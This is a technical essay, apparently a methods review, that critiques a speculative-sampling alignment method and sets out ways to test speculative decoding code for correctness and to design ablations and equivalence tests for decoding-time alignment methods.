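This is the proxy-tuning formula from earlier, with the SFT draft as the untuned small model. So the corrected version of SSS is a faster way to sample from a proxy-tuned model, and the published version is a distorted form of proxy tuning. Proxy tuning is therefore the baseline the paper's comparisons most need.

The theorem is about whole replies, and the corrected rule still wouldn't sample those from the RLHF optimum. If the assumption about the draft holds for whole replies, the corrected rule gives a reply y the probability p(y) · w(y), divided by Z(s) and by the product of c over all the steps in y. As with other token-level reweighting, this probability matches the optimum only if the product is the same for every reply. Even with a reward model, Geuter and colleagues claim only to approximate the same optimum.

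SSS reduces to sampling from a single model in the same two cases as proxy tuning. It samples from the target if d = s and from the aligned draft if p = s. If c = 1 at every step, SSS is identical to proxy tuning and also matches the optimum for whole replies.

Real models won't meet any of these conditions exactly, so the aligned draft generally does affect the output. The objection to draft-only alignment under the standard rule therefore doesn't apply to SSS, but it is still unclear whether the effect is the intended one.

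### Reading the results tables

Li and colleagues tested three pairs of models, using HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured quality by "gold reward", the average score from a separate reward model. The table below combines results from two of their tables.

| Target and draft | Pretrained draft | SFT draft | Aligned draft | Target, plain sampling | Target, standard speculation |
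|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Qwama-0.5B | 4.29 | 3.49 | 3.75 | 5.63 | 5.74 |
| OPT-6.7B, OPT-125M | 3.46 | 3.55 | 3.18 | 3.21 | 2.00 |
| OPT-13B, OPT-350M | 3.35 | 3.59 | 3.45 | 3.13 | 3.85 |

#### Two columns that should agree

The last two columns should be equal apart from noise, because standard speculative sampling preserves the target model's distribution. The paper doesn't specify which draft it used for standard speculation, but the choice doesn't affect the expected score. The scores are close for the Llama pair. For the OPT pairs, they differ by 1.21 and 0.72, in opposite directions.

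These scores come from single runs, so noise is the first explanation to consider. The paper doesn't give the number of test prompts, but an example command in *Efficient Test-Time Alignment for LLMs*, on the GitHub account that hosts the code (lblaoke), uses 300. If each score averages one reply to each of 300 prompts, and scores for different replies to the same prompt have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 0.08σ.

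For a gap to be no more than two standard errors, σ must be at least 0.7 for the Llama pair, 4.4 for OPT-13B and 7.4 for OPT-6.7B. A σ of 0.7 is easy to believe, so noise could explain the Llama gap. It could also explain the OPT-13B gap if the reward model's scores vary a lot. But a σ of 7.4 is hard to believe when all the averages in the table lie between 2 and 6, so noise is a poor explanation for the OPT-6.7B gap unless the test used far fewer prompts.

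Some of the draft's distribution might instead be leaking into the output. A mixture of whole replies from the two models would score between them, but 2.00 is below the scores of the target and all three versions of its draft, and 3.85 is above all of them for its pair. A token-by-token mixture could score outside that range, so this doesn't rule out a leak. The cause could also be a difference in temperature or maximum length, or an error in the acceptance code. Such an error would cast doubt on the SSS results too, since the two methods probably share much of that code.

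*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that looks closer to what the proof predicts. GPT-4o compared a method labelled "Speculative-Decoding" with plain sampling on 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, and the method won or tied 50.2% of the time with one 7B model and 50.4% with another. However, the paper cites the same source for this method and for speculative rejection, a faster form of best-of-N, so the result may not be a test of exact speculation.

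#### Drafts that got worse with preference training

SSS uses the ratio d/s to represent the reward, so preference training should have raised the draft's own gold reward. It did so only for Qwama. OPT-125M fell from 3.55 to 3.18 and OPT-350M from 3.59 to 3.45, though the second drop is small enough to be noise. Even Qwama's aligned version scored 3.75, well below the 4.29 of the pretrained model it came from.

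Li and colleagues also report implicit reward accuracy, which measures how often a model ranks the preferred reply in a pair above the rejected one. Qwama scored 0.43 both before and after preference training, which is worse than guessing. They conclude that no single metric captures the quality of a draft, and that DPO gives the best trade-off. That may be true of drafts in general, but the theorem specifically requires d/s to track the reward.

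It is hard to see how the theory explains the gains reported for the OPT pairs. If multiplying the small model by d/s lowers its gold reward, multiplying the target by d/s would probably lower the target's too. Yet SSS reportedly scored higher than the other test-time methods throughout.

The SFT drafts' scores suggest another source for the gains. Both OPT SFT drafts scored higher alone than their targets did, although the targets have 37 to 54 times as many parameters. The reward model may give higher scores to a style of reply that supervised fine-tuning teaches. If so, any rule that keeps some of the draft's style could raise the score, whether or not the draft had preference training.

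#### An exponent that departs from the theorem

Li and colleagues also tried replacing d with d^γ in the distribution that replacements are drawn from, to compensate for imperfect drafts. The theorem corresponds to γ = 1. The best γ on OPT-13B with OPT-350M was below 0.5.

This modification, which the paper calls slight, can greatly change which replacement tokens are picked. Suppose there are two possible replacements, a common token with d = s = 0.2 and p = 0.3, and a rare one with d = s = 0.001 and p = 0.003. The program picks the rare token 2% of the time with γ = 1, 22% of the time with γ = 0.5, and slightly more than half the time with γ = 0.25.

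A lower γ also reduces the aligned draft's influence on replacements, and γ = 0 removes it. If the theorem described what makes SSS work, the score should peak near γ = 1. A peak below γ = 0.5 suggests that the ratio d/s is a poor estimate of the reward weight, that the gains have another cause, or both.

#### Scoring above the optimum's approximations

To test whether SSS approaches the RLHF optimum, Li and colleagues compared it with two publicly available Llama 3 8B models, one trained with DPO and the other with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The DPO model scored 4.85, the PPO model 5.62, and SSS 6.14. They argue that the trained models scored lower because both only approximate the optimum.

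But the optimum doesn't have the highest reward, because it gives up some reward to stay close to the original model. A method can exceed the optimum's reward by moving further from the original model, as best-of-N does with a large N. So scoring above the trained models isn't evidence that a method is close to the optimum. A better test would compare the method's reward with that of a model trained on the same preferences as the draft, with both at the same divergence from the target.

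The trained models are also weak baselines. On this metric, plain sampling from the unaligned target they started from scored 5.63, slightly above PPO and well above DPO.

### What the method gets right

Li and colleagues identified a real problem with using an aligned draft model under the standard acceptance rule. OPT-6.7B accepted 33% of the ordinary OPT-125M's proposals but only 8% of the aligned version's. For OPT-13B, acceptance fell from 42% to 13%. With four proposals per round, 33% acceptance gives about 1.5 tokens per pass of the target model, and 8% gives about 1.1. The aligned draft therefore loses most of the speedup and does not make the output more aligned. Changing the acceptance rule is the right response to both problems.

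The Llama result is also encouraging, though it comes from a single run. SSS scored 6.14, against 5.63 for plain sampling and 3.75 for the aligned draft alone, so it is clearly not just reproducing the draft. Its gain of 0.51 over plain sampling is several times the unexplained difference of 0.11 between plain sampling and standard speculation for that pair.

SSS needs no reward model during generation and took less time than best-of-N, the baseline for the published speedups, so it is useful for anyone who would otherwise run best-of-N. But it took longer than plain sampling from the target, so speculation didn't make up for the method's overhead. Ordinary proxy tuning might be just as fast. By parameter count, its two small-model passes add about 4% to the computation for OPT-6.7B and 13% for Llama 3 8B, though small models usually take longer to run than their parameter counts suggest.

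Li and colleagues acknowledge several limitations, all concerning the quality of the draft. The theorem assumes a well-aligned draft, which is hard to verify because the true reward function is unknown. Performance also depends on how the draft's training was tuned, and a draft aligned for one task may do badly on others. The missing constant is a separate problem that a perfect draft wouldn't fix.

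### Four runs that would settle the question

All of these should use the same prompts, temperature and length limit, with several random seeds. Every comparison should include plain sampling and standard speculation, since a gap between them means something is wrong with the setup.

1. Use the SFT draft in place of the aligned draft, with γ = 1. The rule then reduces to exact speculative sampling, so the score should match plain sampling from the target. Any gain that survives has nothing to do with preference training.
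2. Train a draft with DPO on the same pairs of replies, but choose at random which reply in each pair counts as preferred. This placebo draft has been through the same training procedure without learning any human preferences. If SSS scores as well with it as with the real aligned draft, the preferences are inert.
3. Run ordinary proxy tuning with the same two small models and no speculation, and record c at every step. If c stays near 1 and the scores match, SSS is proxy tuning in practice, and the remaining question is which runs faster. If SSS scores higher, the extra reward comes from the distortion in its rule.
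4. Choose γ on one set of prompts and test it on another, alongside γ = 1 and γ = 0. If γ = 0 does as well as the tuned value, the aligned draft contributes nothing to the replacements, and any benefit has to come from the tokens it proposes.

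## Testing whether the running code samples from the claimed distribution

In the audit of SSS, standard speculative sampling from OPT-6.7B scored well below plain sampling, although the two methods provably sample from the same distribution. The gap comes from chance, rounding or a bug, not from the draft model's alignment.

The proof covers a procedure, and a program can depart from that procedure in many places. In *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) set out conditions that the whole program must meet. It must use the probabilities that the draft tokens were actually sampled from, use fresh random numbers at each position, compute the target's distribution only from the text before that position, and check after every token whether to stop. Even a program that meets these conditions departs from the proof's assumption of exact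 arithmetic, because GPUs round their results.

### Fixed probability tables

The test that takes the least compute needs no language model. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, wrote a speculative decoder for a laptop and first tested its accept-or-replace function alone. The test runs the function 50,000 times on two fixed probability tables, one for the target and one for the draft, and compares the output frequencies with the target's table. Chordiya found no significant deviation across four pairs of 30-token tables.

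This test is very sensitive to errors in the rule. If a program draws replacements from the target instead of the residual distribution, then with draft A from the earlier example it outputs "Sorry" 14% of the time instead of 10%. Over 50,000 trials the standard error is about 0.13 percentage points, so this 4-point difference would be about 30 standard errors.

Testing with the tables can't catch a program that passes the wrong probabilities to a correct function, as in the common off-by-one error where the program compares a draft token with the target's distribution for the neighbouring position. Chordiya therefore ran the whole decoder on mock models, which are larger tables. Greedy outputs matched exactly at all four draft lengths. The sampled token counts gave a p-value of 0.029, above Chordiya's threshold of 0.01, so the program passed. A correct program gives a value that low about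 once in 34 runs, so a rerun with new random seeds would have been worthwhile.

### Tiny models with every output enumerated

Ding and colleagues ran real serving software on tiny random models. The vocabulary had seven tokens and each reply had at most three, so only a few hundred replies were possible and a program could calculate the exact probability of each one. They drew 200,000 replies with speculation on and 200,000 with it off. The drafts came from prompt lookup, which copies whatever followed the latest few tokens when they appeared earlier in the text, so there was no draft model whose alignment could matter.

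The study focused on logits processors, the functions that adjust logits before the softmax. They ban words, enforce a minimum length, add watermarks and apply classifier-free guidance, so many decoding-time alignment methods can run as processors. A speculative program can give a processor the wrong text or call it at the wrong time even when the model's logits are correct, and Ding and colleagues found both faults.

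In llama-cpp-python, a library for running models locally, processors received the text so far plus draft tokens that the target model hadn't verified. A rule requiring at least three tokens counted the draft tokens as already written and let the reply end too soon. This shifted the distribution of replies by a total variation distance of at least 0.147. With a test rule that allowed different tokens at odd and even positions, about 12% of replies contained a forbidden token, compared with none when speculation was off.

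In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, guidance and the SynthID watermark both store text between calls. Prompt lookup ran them on draft tokens before those tokens were verified, and the library never undid the updates to the stored text. On the tiny models, the watermarked distribution shifted by at least 0.64 and the guided one by at least 0.014. Ding and colleagues then patched the guidance and minimum-length faults and drew fresh samples. The remaining gap was at most about 0.003 on the events they had chosen to monitor.

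They also tested a vLLM version from May 2025 with known faults. It ignored several settings, including banned-word lists, when checking draft tokens. The tests caught the faults in all 45 configurations where they could appear. A team that relied on a banned-word list for safety would have lost part of its protection by turning on speculative decoding, which is meant only to save time. According to the source code, version 0.30.0 either fixes the handling of these settings or blocks their use with speculative decoding.

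An auditor can detect a difference without the exact probabilities by using a permutation test, which pools the replies from both settings, shuffles their labels many times, and checks whether the real labels give an unusually large difference. This test caught the guidance fault in 19 of 20 configurations, while Ding and colleagues' own method caught it in 8. Their method requires evidence of a shift larger than one percentage point, which is harder to show than a difference of any size. The exact probabilities can also expose a fault that is present both with and without speculation.

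Passing such a test is weak evidence that the code samples from the claimed distribution. Even with 200,000 replies per setting, Ding and colleagues' method had only about an even chance of detecting a shift of 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points in the probability of one event. In one configuration, prompt lookup never proposed a token, so the test compared ordinary decoding with itself. They recorded that result as inconclusive and described the other configurations that showed no difference as "not rejected". Tests on tiny models also can't detect faults that appear only in long texts or large batches.

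### Greedy comparison on a real model

At temperature zero, exact speculative decoding should reproduce the target's output token for token, so comparing greedy outputs is a good way to find bookkeeping errors. This comparison can't test the acceptance probabilities or the residual distribution, because greedy decoding uses neither, so a program that draws replacements from the target instead of the residual distribution would pass.

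#### Faults in batched decoding

In *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding*, Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025) applied greedy comparison to programs that process several prompts together. In each round, such a program accepts different numbers of draft tokens for different replies, so their lengths differ. For each reply, it must track every token's position number, the mask that controls which tokens the model attends to, and the cache of intermediate results from earlier tokens.

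Two published implementations, BSP and DSD, did not track these correctly. Given the prompt "The weather today is", BSP repeated the word "not", and DSD's output began with placeholders for unknown words. Both had been reported to run at competitive speeds.

The table gives results for Vicuna-7B. "Exact" is the percentage of replies identical to those from ordinary decoding of one prompt at a time, and "partial" is the percentage of tokens before the first difference.

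| | One prompt: exact | Partial | Batch of four: exact | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | | | 53.8 | 98.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues' corrected method | 97.3 | 98.6 | 92.1 | 98.6 |
| BSP | 1.9 | 39.7 | 0.2 | 31.3 |
| DSD | 0.0 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

The partial scores help locate a fault. DSD goes wrong almost immediately, which suggests incorrect position numbers. BSP starts well but deteriorates as errors build up in the cache. Zhang and colleagues warn that ROUGE, a score based on word overlap, can miss such failures because repetitive text can still score reasonably well.

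DSD also drew the bonus token, the extra token after a fully accepted round, from the draft model instead of the target. This fault alone could create a false result in an alignment study, because with draft A's 60% acceptance rate and four proposals per round, about one token in 18 would come directly from the aligned draft.

In the first row of the table, ordinary batching without speculation reproduced only 53.8% of the replies exactly, so an exact-match score below 100% doesn't prove that a speculative decoder is faulty.

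#### Rounding

A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many tokens it processes together. In 16-bit arithmetic, the order can change the last digits of a logit. If the top two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

*Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) measured how number format affects Orthrus, a model that drafts and verifies its own tokens. It compared Orthrus's replies to 1,190 prompts with those of the ordinary model Orthrus is built on. The replies matched exactly for 45% of prompts in BF16, a common 16-bit format, 87% in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, and 100% in 32-bit arithmetic. Since only the number format changed, rounding is a convincing explanation for the mismatches.

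The match rate in BF16 also varied by task, from 88% for English grammar corrections to 11% for English poems. Replies matched less often when the ordinary model's word choices were less certain. Despite these differences, Koziev and colleagues found no systematic drop in benchmark performance.

*FACT* (Fares, Hajj Hassan and colleagues, 2026) compared speculative and ordinary decoding and found that they agreed at all 52,224 positions tested in 32-bit arithmetic. In BF16, given the same preceding text each time, the two methods disagreed at 128 of 12,800 positions. All 128 disagreements were near-ties, and about 92% were exact ties in the recorded logits. If disagreements were independent, this 1% rate would mean that only 28% of 128-token replies matched in full.

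*Vision Is Not Overhead* (2026) proves, for its own decoder, that rounding can change the greedy output only where the gap between the top two logits is no larger than the disturbance from rounding. An auditor can therefore look at the gap where two replies first differ to see whether rounding could explain the difference.

In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) recorded the gap between the top two logits for a small Qwen model in BF16. Verifying four draft tokens at a time changed 90 of 150 greedy replies, while rerunning ordinary decoding changed none of 60. Wherever speculation first changed a reply, the gap was at most 0.25, so the leading token was at most 1.28 times as likely as the runner-up. The median gap over all positions was 3.12, and a first difference at a gap that large would suggest a fault. Recording the gaps would also be a good way to check Kadadekar's view that rounding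 explains why some speculative outputs differed from the target model's.

Small gaps don't prove that a program is correct, because a fault that disturbs the logits only slightly would also appear first at near-ties. *SpecPilot* (2026) uses token forcing, which checks every token statistically against a standard implementation. This avoids rejecting correct systems, which happens when a test requires identical outputs, and missing faulty ones, which happens when a test measures task accuracy.

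Where possible, it is better to remove the rounding difference, which 32-bit arithmetic usually does for small models. Chordiya ran the greedy comparison in 32-bit arithmetic on a CPU because the laptop's GPU software shifted logits by up to 0.1 when it processed five tokens together instead of one at a time.

Khan and Kumar R found another way to make decoding with and without drafts agree, which also works in BF16. They made every pass after the prompt process five positions, filling the unused ones with a dummy token. The two kinds of decoding then agreed on all 100 prompts. Switching to single-token passes only at near-ties reduced the number of changed replies only from 61 to 58 out of 100, because those passes were reading cache entries that wider passes had written with different rounding.

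### Sampled distributions on chosen events

Sampling from a real model at the temperature people use takes the most compute of any test, but it checks the whole program. Chordiya compared 9,209 tokens generated with speculation and 9,214 without, using a 1.5-billion-parameter target, and found no detectable difference (p = 0.976). However, the test only counted how often each token appeared overall, so a program that moved refusals from harmful requests to harmless ones could still pass.

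It is better to choose events that match the claim, such as refusing a harmful request, using a banned word or ending too early. The choice can determine whether a test detects a fault. In llama-cpp-python, the minimum-length fault moved the distribution of reply lengths by 14 percentage points but the distribution of first tokens by only 0.3 points.

Ding and colleagues measured the guidance fault on SmolLM2, a trained model with 135 million parameters, using a chosen event. The event was that the first token of the reply belonged to a fixed set of 1,021 tokens. For a prompt about Paris, guidance's second pass should have started from the prompt's last word, "is", but the earlier calls on draft tokens made it start from "is the capital is", so it subtracted the wrong logits.

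| Setting, with 1,024 replies each | Probability of the event |
|---|---|
| Guidance, ordinary decoding | 80.4% |
| Guidance, prompt lookup | 14.2% |
| Guidance with its history rebuilt, prompt lookup | 81.3% |

Speculation lowered the event's probability by at least 60 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Ding and colleagues chose both the prompt and the event using a pilot study, so this result shows how large the effect can be but doesn't measure how common it is. In another test with eight prompts, six had the wrong history at the first token, which shifted the next-token distribution by 0.2 to 38 percentage points.

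Someone who ran guidance with speculation on and compared it to an unguided baseline could easily have attributed such a shift to guidance. Repeating the comparison with speculation off would have revealed the mistake.

The number of replies limits how small a difference a sampled comparison can detect. For an event with a probability near one half, 1,000 replies per setting give a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points on the difference, and 10,000 give about 1.4. A test that finds no difference can still have missed one smaller than this margin.

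### A null condition for the whole experiment

An experiment's prompts, judge and analysis code can each create a false difference too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) checks the whole experiment at once by including exact speculative sampling among the methods it compares. Kaplan calls this method the implementation null because its true effect is zero.

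Kaplan sampled the unmodified model twice on each of 220 prompts, sampled every other method once, and had a language model rate the replies from 1 to 7. A systematic difference between the two ordinary samples would mean the judge or the analysis is biased. If the ordinary samples agree with each other but the speculative ones differ from them, the fault is in the decoder. During development, this check exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality.

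On Qwen2.5-7B, the null differed from ordinary sampling by +0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.16. On Llama 3.1 8B, it differed by −0.14, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The Llama result could be chance, since Kaplan made four null comparisons and, if there were no real differences, at least one of four independent intervals would exclude zero nearly one time in five. But it may have a real cause, because speculative replies to hard problems averaged 1,185 tokens, compared with 874 for ordinary ones. A run in which the target model served as its own draft model was too noisy to settle the question. Until the shift is explained, a similar difference between another method and ordinary sampling on that setup would be weak evidence that the method caused it.

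Many alignment methods have a null setting of their own. The most useful null keeps all the code running:

- For contrastive decoding, setting the strength a to 0 might make the program skip the second pass. Giving both passes the same prompt keeps the second pass active, and its logits should cancel.
- For best-of-N, every reply can get the same reward, with ties broken at random.
- For SSS, the SFT draft can take the aligned draft's place, as in the audit above.

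### A procedure for a fixed budget

An auditor with the code and limited compute can follow the steps below. If a step fails, the auditor should fix the program and repeat that step with new random seeds before continuing.

1. Record the software version, number format, batch size, temperature and processors. Read the code to see which model supplies the bonus token and what text the processors receive. Make the program log how many draft tokens it proposes and accepts, since a test with no proposals says nothing about speculation.
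2. Run the accept-or-replace function 50,000 times on each of several pairs of probability tables.
3. Run the full program on a tiny random model, using the same processors and stopping rules as the real experiment. Compare speculation on and off with a permutation test. Ding and colleagues' main study drew 17.8 million replies in about 34 CPU core-hours, so this step doesn't need a GPU.
4. Compare greedy outputs on about 100 prompts, in 32-bit arithmetic or with passes of fixed width. Include a second run of ordinary decoding to confirm that it reproduces itself. If neither way of controlling rounding is practical, check the logit gap at each first difference.
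5. Spend the rest of the budget on sampled replies at the real temperature. Choose the event in advance, and divide the replies among plain sampling, the null setting and the method. A budget of 20,000 replies gives a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points for each comparison, so if the claimed effect is smaller than that, the auditor needs a larger budget or a narrower question.

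## Designing ablations that expose an inert component

Once the code has passed its tests, an ablation removes or replaces one part of the method and measures the result again. If the relevant behaviour doesn't change, the part is inert.

### Why removal can mislead

In the usual ablation, researchers delete a component and attribute the resulting drop in score to it. That attribution can be mistaken even when the scores are accurate.

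Researchers often tune the settings for the full method and then keep them for the reduced one, which can exaggerate the effect of the removed component. Nguyen and colleagues tested min-p on GSM8K with the Mistral 7B model. At a temperature of 1.5, the model solved 18.4% of the problems with min-p and none with temperature sampling alone. But 1.5 is a poor temperature for arithmetic. Greedy decoding solved 39.4%, and the best score with min-p at its recommended thresholds was 40.3%. Retuning the temperature for both versions therefore shrinks the difference from 18 points to 1, which is about one standard error.

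Ablating one component at a time can make redundant components look inert. If two filters catch the same harmful replies, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets those replies through.

Removing a component can also change temperature, length or compute. In adversarial contrastive decoding with α = 0.5, deleting the second pass halves the sampling temperature wherever the two passes agree. Deleting a verification step reduces compute and often shortens the text. A placebo control avoids this problem by keeping the side effects and removing only the information the component supposedly carries.

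### What each control rules out

These controls are easiest to describe for a contrastive method, which adds a correction to each token's logit. They also work for rewards, thresholds and other signals.

Removing the component takes the least work, so it is still a sensible first step. If the behaviour changes, the component has some effect at those settings, but the reason is unknown.

**Noise of matched size** tests whether any disturbance as large as the correction would work equally well. A simple version shuffles the correction's values among the tokens at each step. However, a component can beat noise while doing little more than changing the temperature. For example, adding a correction of +1, 0 and −1 to the toy scores of 3, 2 and 0 gives probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%, almost the same as using a temperature of 0.5 without the correction. If a shuffle turns the correction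 into −1, +1 and 0, the probabilities become 25.9%, 70.5% and 3.5%, which will usually produce worse text. The ablation therefore also needs a temperature control, with the temperature set to give the same average entropy as the full method.

**One constant for all inputs** replaces the signal with its average, or with a single tuned value. If the constant does as well, the component is a fixed setting and doesn't need to run for every prompt. (A later section describes noise and constant controls on contrastive decoding.)

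Min-p is a good test case because its cut-off rises and falls with the top token's probability, and Nguyen and colleagues credit this adaptation for its results. Replacing the adaptive cut-off with a constant gives ε-sampling, an older method that drops every token below a fixed probability. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, ran both methods on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and took a majority vote over 32 answers. On GSM8K, min-p scored 46.6% and a fixed cut-off of 0.05 scored 46.7%, compared with 38.6% for no cut-off. On two sets of broader reasoning questions, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 points. Removing unlikely tokens helped this model, but adapting the cut-off had no visible benefit.

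Nguyen and colleagues had found ε-sampling far worse than min-p. It scored 0.6% on GSM8K at a temperature of 1.5, against 18.4% for min-p. But they tried only cut-offs of 0.0002 and 0.0009, at least 50 times smaller than 0.05. The models and temperatures differ too, so the two results don't contradict each other, but how well a constant control performs depends on the constant chosen.

**Shuffling the signal between inputs** gives each prompt the signal computed for another prompt. This keeps the signal's range of values but breaks its connection to the prompt. If the signal helps, the full method should beat both the shuffled version and the version with the signal removed. Beating the shuffled version alone isn't enough, because a mismatched signal can perform worse than no signal.

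**Reversing the signal** should push the score below the level you get by removing it, if the signal's direction matters. If both directions raise the score, the gain must come from something they share, such as extra randomness. Kadadekar used a draft model with reversed preferences as this kind of control. A lower score after reversal doesn't rule out a temperature effect, because a correction that sharpens the distribution will flatten it when reversed.

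Contrastive decoding usually comes with a plausibility constraint that filters tokens, so it is important to test the filter alone. Removing the contrast leaves something close to min-p sampling and shows how much the filter contributes by itself.

**Giving a simple method equal tuning and compute** rules them out as the source of the gain. Trying more settings raises the best score even when the settings are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, the best of ten equally good settings will look 1.5 points better than it is, on average. Tuning both methods on one set of prompts and reporting scores on another removes this bias. To equalize compute, a method that uses two passes per token should, for example, be compared with a baseline that can use the second pass to generate another reply.

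The table matches common claims with the control most likely to refute them.

| Claimed mechanism | Simpler explanation | Decisive control |
|---|---|---|
| A second pass isolates what is specific to the prompt | A fixed token bias | The average correction, used for every prompt |
| A contrast removes false statements | The plausibility filter removes unlikely tokens | The filter without the contrast |
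| Steering makes the model follow instructions better | A lower temperature | Temperature sampling with matched entropy |
| A reward model selects better replies | It selects longer replies | Rewards shuffled among replies of similar length to the same prompt |
| A draft model carries human preferences into the text | Any further training has the same effect | A draft trained on randomly labelled preferences |
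| A threshold adapts to the model's confidence | Any sensible threshold helps | One fixed threshold, tuned equally |
| Varying the prompt brings out hidden knowledge | Any added variation helps | Random answers mixed in until the entropy matches |

### Testing for equivalence

An ablation that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small, so calling a component inert requires an equivalence test. The auditor first fixes the margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The standard procedure then uses two one-sided tests, known as TOST. If D is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the two versions count as equivalent at the 5% level when

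(D + δ)/SE > 1.645 and (D − δ)/SE < −1.645.

Together these conditions reject every true difference of δ or more in either direction. They hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval, D ± 1.645 · SE, lies entirely between −δ and δ. For success rates p1 and p2, each measured on n separate prompts,

SE = √( p1(1 − p1)/n + p2(1 − p2)/n ).

The table shows what can happen at a success rate of about 80% with a margin of 3 points.

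| Prompts per version | Observed difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 | −2.2 to 6.2 | No | No |
| 3,050 | 0.5 | −1.2 to 2.2 | No | Yes |
| 3,050 | 2.5 | 0.8 to 4.2 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.6 to 2.4 | Yes | Yes |

The first row is inconclusive, though papers often report such results as "no difference". In the last row, the component has a real effect that is too small to matter by the auditor's standard.

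The margin should be well below the gain that the method's designers claim. A margin of 3 points is reasonable for a claimed gain of 15 and useless for a claimed gain of 3. It can also help to express the margin as an effect size, because 3 points mean more near 100% than near 50%. Cohen's h, the scale Kadadekar used, is

h = 2 · arcsin(√p1) − 2 · arcsin(√p2).

A rise from 80% to 83% has a Cohen's h of 0.08, while a rise from 96% to 99% has an h of 0.20. The second rise cuts failures by three quarters, which could matter a great deal for a safety filter.

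#### How many prompts a test needs

To detect a true difference d with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p)/d²

prompts. At a base rate of 80% and a difference of 3 points, this is 7.84 × 0.32/0.0009, or about 2,800.

To show equivalence with the same power when the true difference is zero, each version needs about

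n = (1.645 + 1.28)² · 2p(1 − p)/δ².

A margin of 3 points needs about 3,050 prompts per version. The 0.84 becomes 1.28 because the result has to pass two tests, and each can have only a 10% chance of failing. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts, and a margin of 1 point needs about 27,400.

Many safety benchmarks are far smaller than this. With 100 prompts per version, the 90% interval extends about 9 points on either side of the observed difference, so the test can't establish equivalence within 3 points even if the two scores are identical.

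A paired design, which runs both versions on the same prompts, can reduce the cost. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the full version succeeds, and c the share on which only the ablated version does. Then

SE = √( (b + c − (b − c)²)/n ).

If the two versions disagree on 10% of prompts, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 860 prompts, and showing equivalence takes about 950. If success on a prompt is unrelated between the versions, they disagree on 32% of prompts, and pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed, which returns to roughly 2,800 for detecting the difference and 3,050 for showing equivalence.

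Drawing several replies to each prompt helps less than adding prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The auditor should average the replies for each prompt before calculating the standard error.

### Positive controls

A null result is convincing only if the experiment could have found an effect. A positive control tests this by introducing an effect of known size and checking whether the experiment detects it. For example, if the success rate is 80%, replacing a random 3.75% of all replies with replies that should certainly fail lowers it to 77%. Making the replacements before the judge scores the replies tests both the judge and the statistical analysis.

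An experiment with 80% power to detect a 3-point drop will miss a planted drop of that size one time in five, even if nothing is wrong. The auditor should therefore plant the drop repeatedly, with different random replacements each time, and check that the experiment detects it about 80% of the time.

Another positive control is to give the component a perfect signal, such as the correct answers in place of a verifier's scores. If the results don't improve, a bug may have disconnected the component, or its strength may be too low to affect the output. The original null result would then be no evidence about the verifier's quality.

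### Min-p under equal tuning

To give each sampler the same amount of tuning, Schaeffer and colleagues drew N settings at random for each one, kept the best score, and averaged that score over 150 repetitions. They did this for every N from 1 to 100, which gave a curve of the best score against tuning effort. In their first sweep, the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of 18 models, and top-p did better for the other three. After they switched to the standard prompt format, min-p did better for two models, both instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2.

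#### The human ratings

The original human study had problems that equal tuning alone wouldn't fix. Nguyen and colleagues pooled all the ratings into one t-test and concluded that min-p scored higher than top-p "across all settings". A pooled test can show only that min-p scored higher on average. To support a claim about all settings, min-p has to score higher in every comparison, and the largest of the twelve p-values in the reanalysis of the high-diversity settings was 0.378.

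Half of the pooled ratings also came from settings with a very weak baseline, top-p with a threshold of 0.1, which is greedy decoding whenever the top token has at least 10% probability. Raters gave its sets of three stories diversity scores of 1.8 to 2.4 out of 10, compared with 5.8 to 7.6 for min-p.

The first version of the paper left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the data. These ratings provide an accidental null test because plain sampling has no diversity setting, so its two sets of stories at each temperature should come from the same distribution. At a temperature of 1, the two sets differed by 0.41 points in quality and 0.58 in diversity. In the high-diversity setting at that temperature, min-p led top-p by 0.35 points in quality and 0.70 in diversity. Every rater read the same three stories per condition, so the study needed more stories, rather than more raters,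 to reduce this noise.

#### The reply from min-p's designers

The revised version of *Turning Up the Heat* includes the missing ratings and corrects a top-p score that Schaeffer and colleagues had questioned. It defends comparisons at fixed temperatures by arguing that users often choose a temperature first, which is a fair point for someone who wants a high temperature for variety. At a temperature of 2, for instance, Mistral 7B scored 26.3% on graduate-level science questions with min-p and 6.5% with top-p.

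Nguyen and colleagues also compared 20 settings of each sampler on both accuracy and diversity, and min-p gave the better trade-off. Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep measured only accuracy, so it doesn't refute this result.

A second human study used software that applies temperature before removing tokens. The library in the first study applied it afterwards, which Nguyen and colleagues believe hid some of min-p's advantage. They say the second study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p led only under conditions where its own scores were lower than under others.

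The revised paper's full results suggest that chance also helped min-p in one other test, in which a language model judged creative writing. Min-p's best setting beat plain sampling 56.5% of the time. The same setting won 52.9% of the time in a run labelled with a different random seed, and the best top-p setting won 51.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points.

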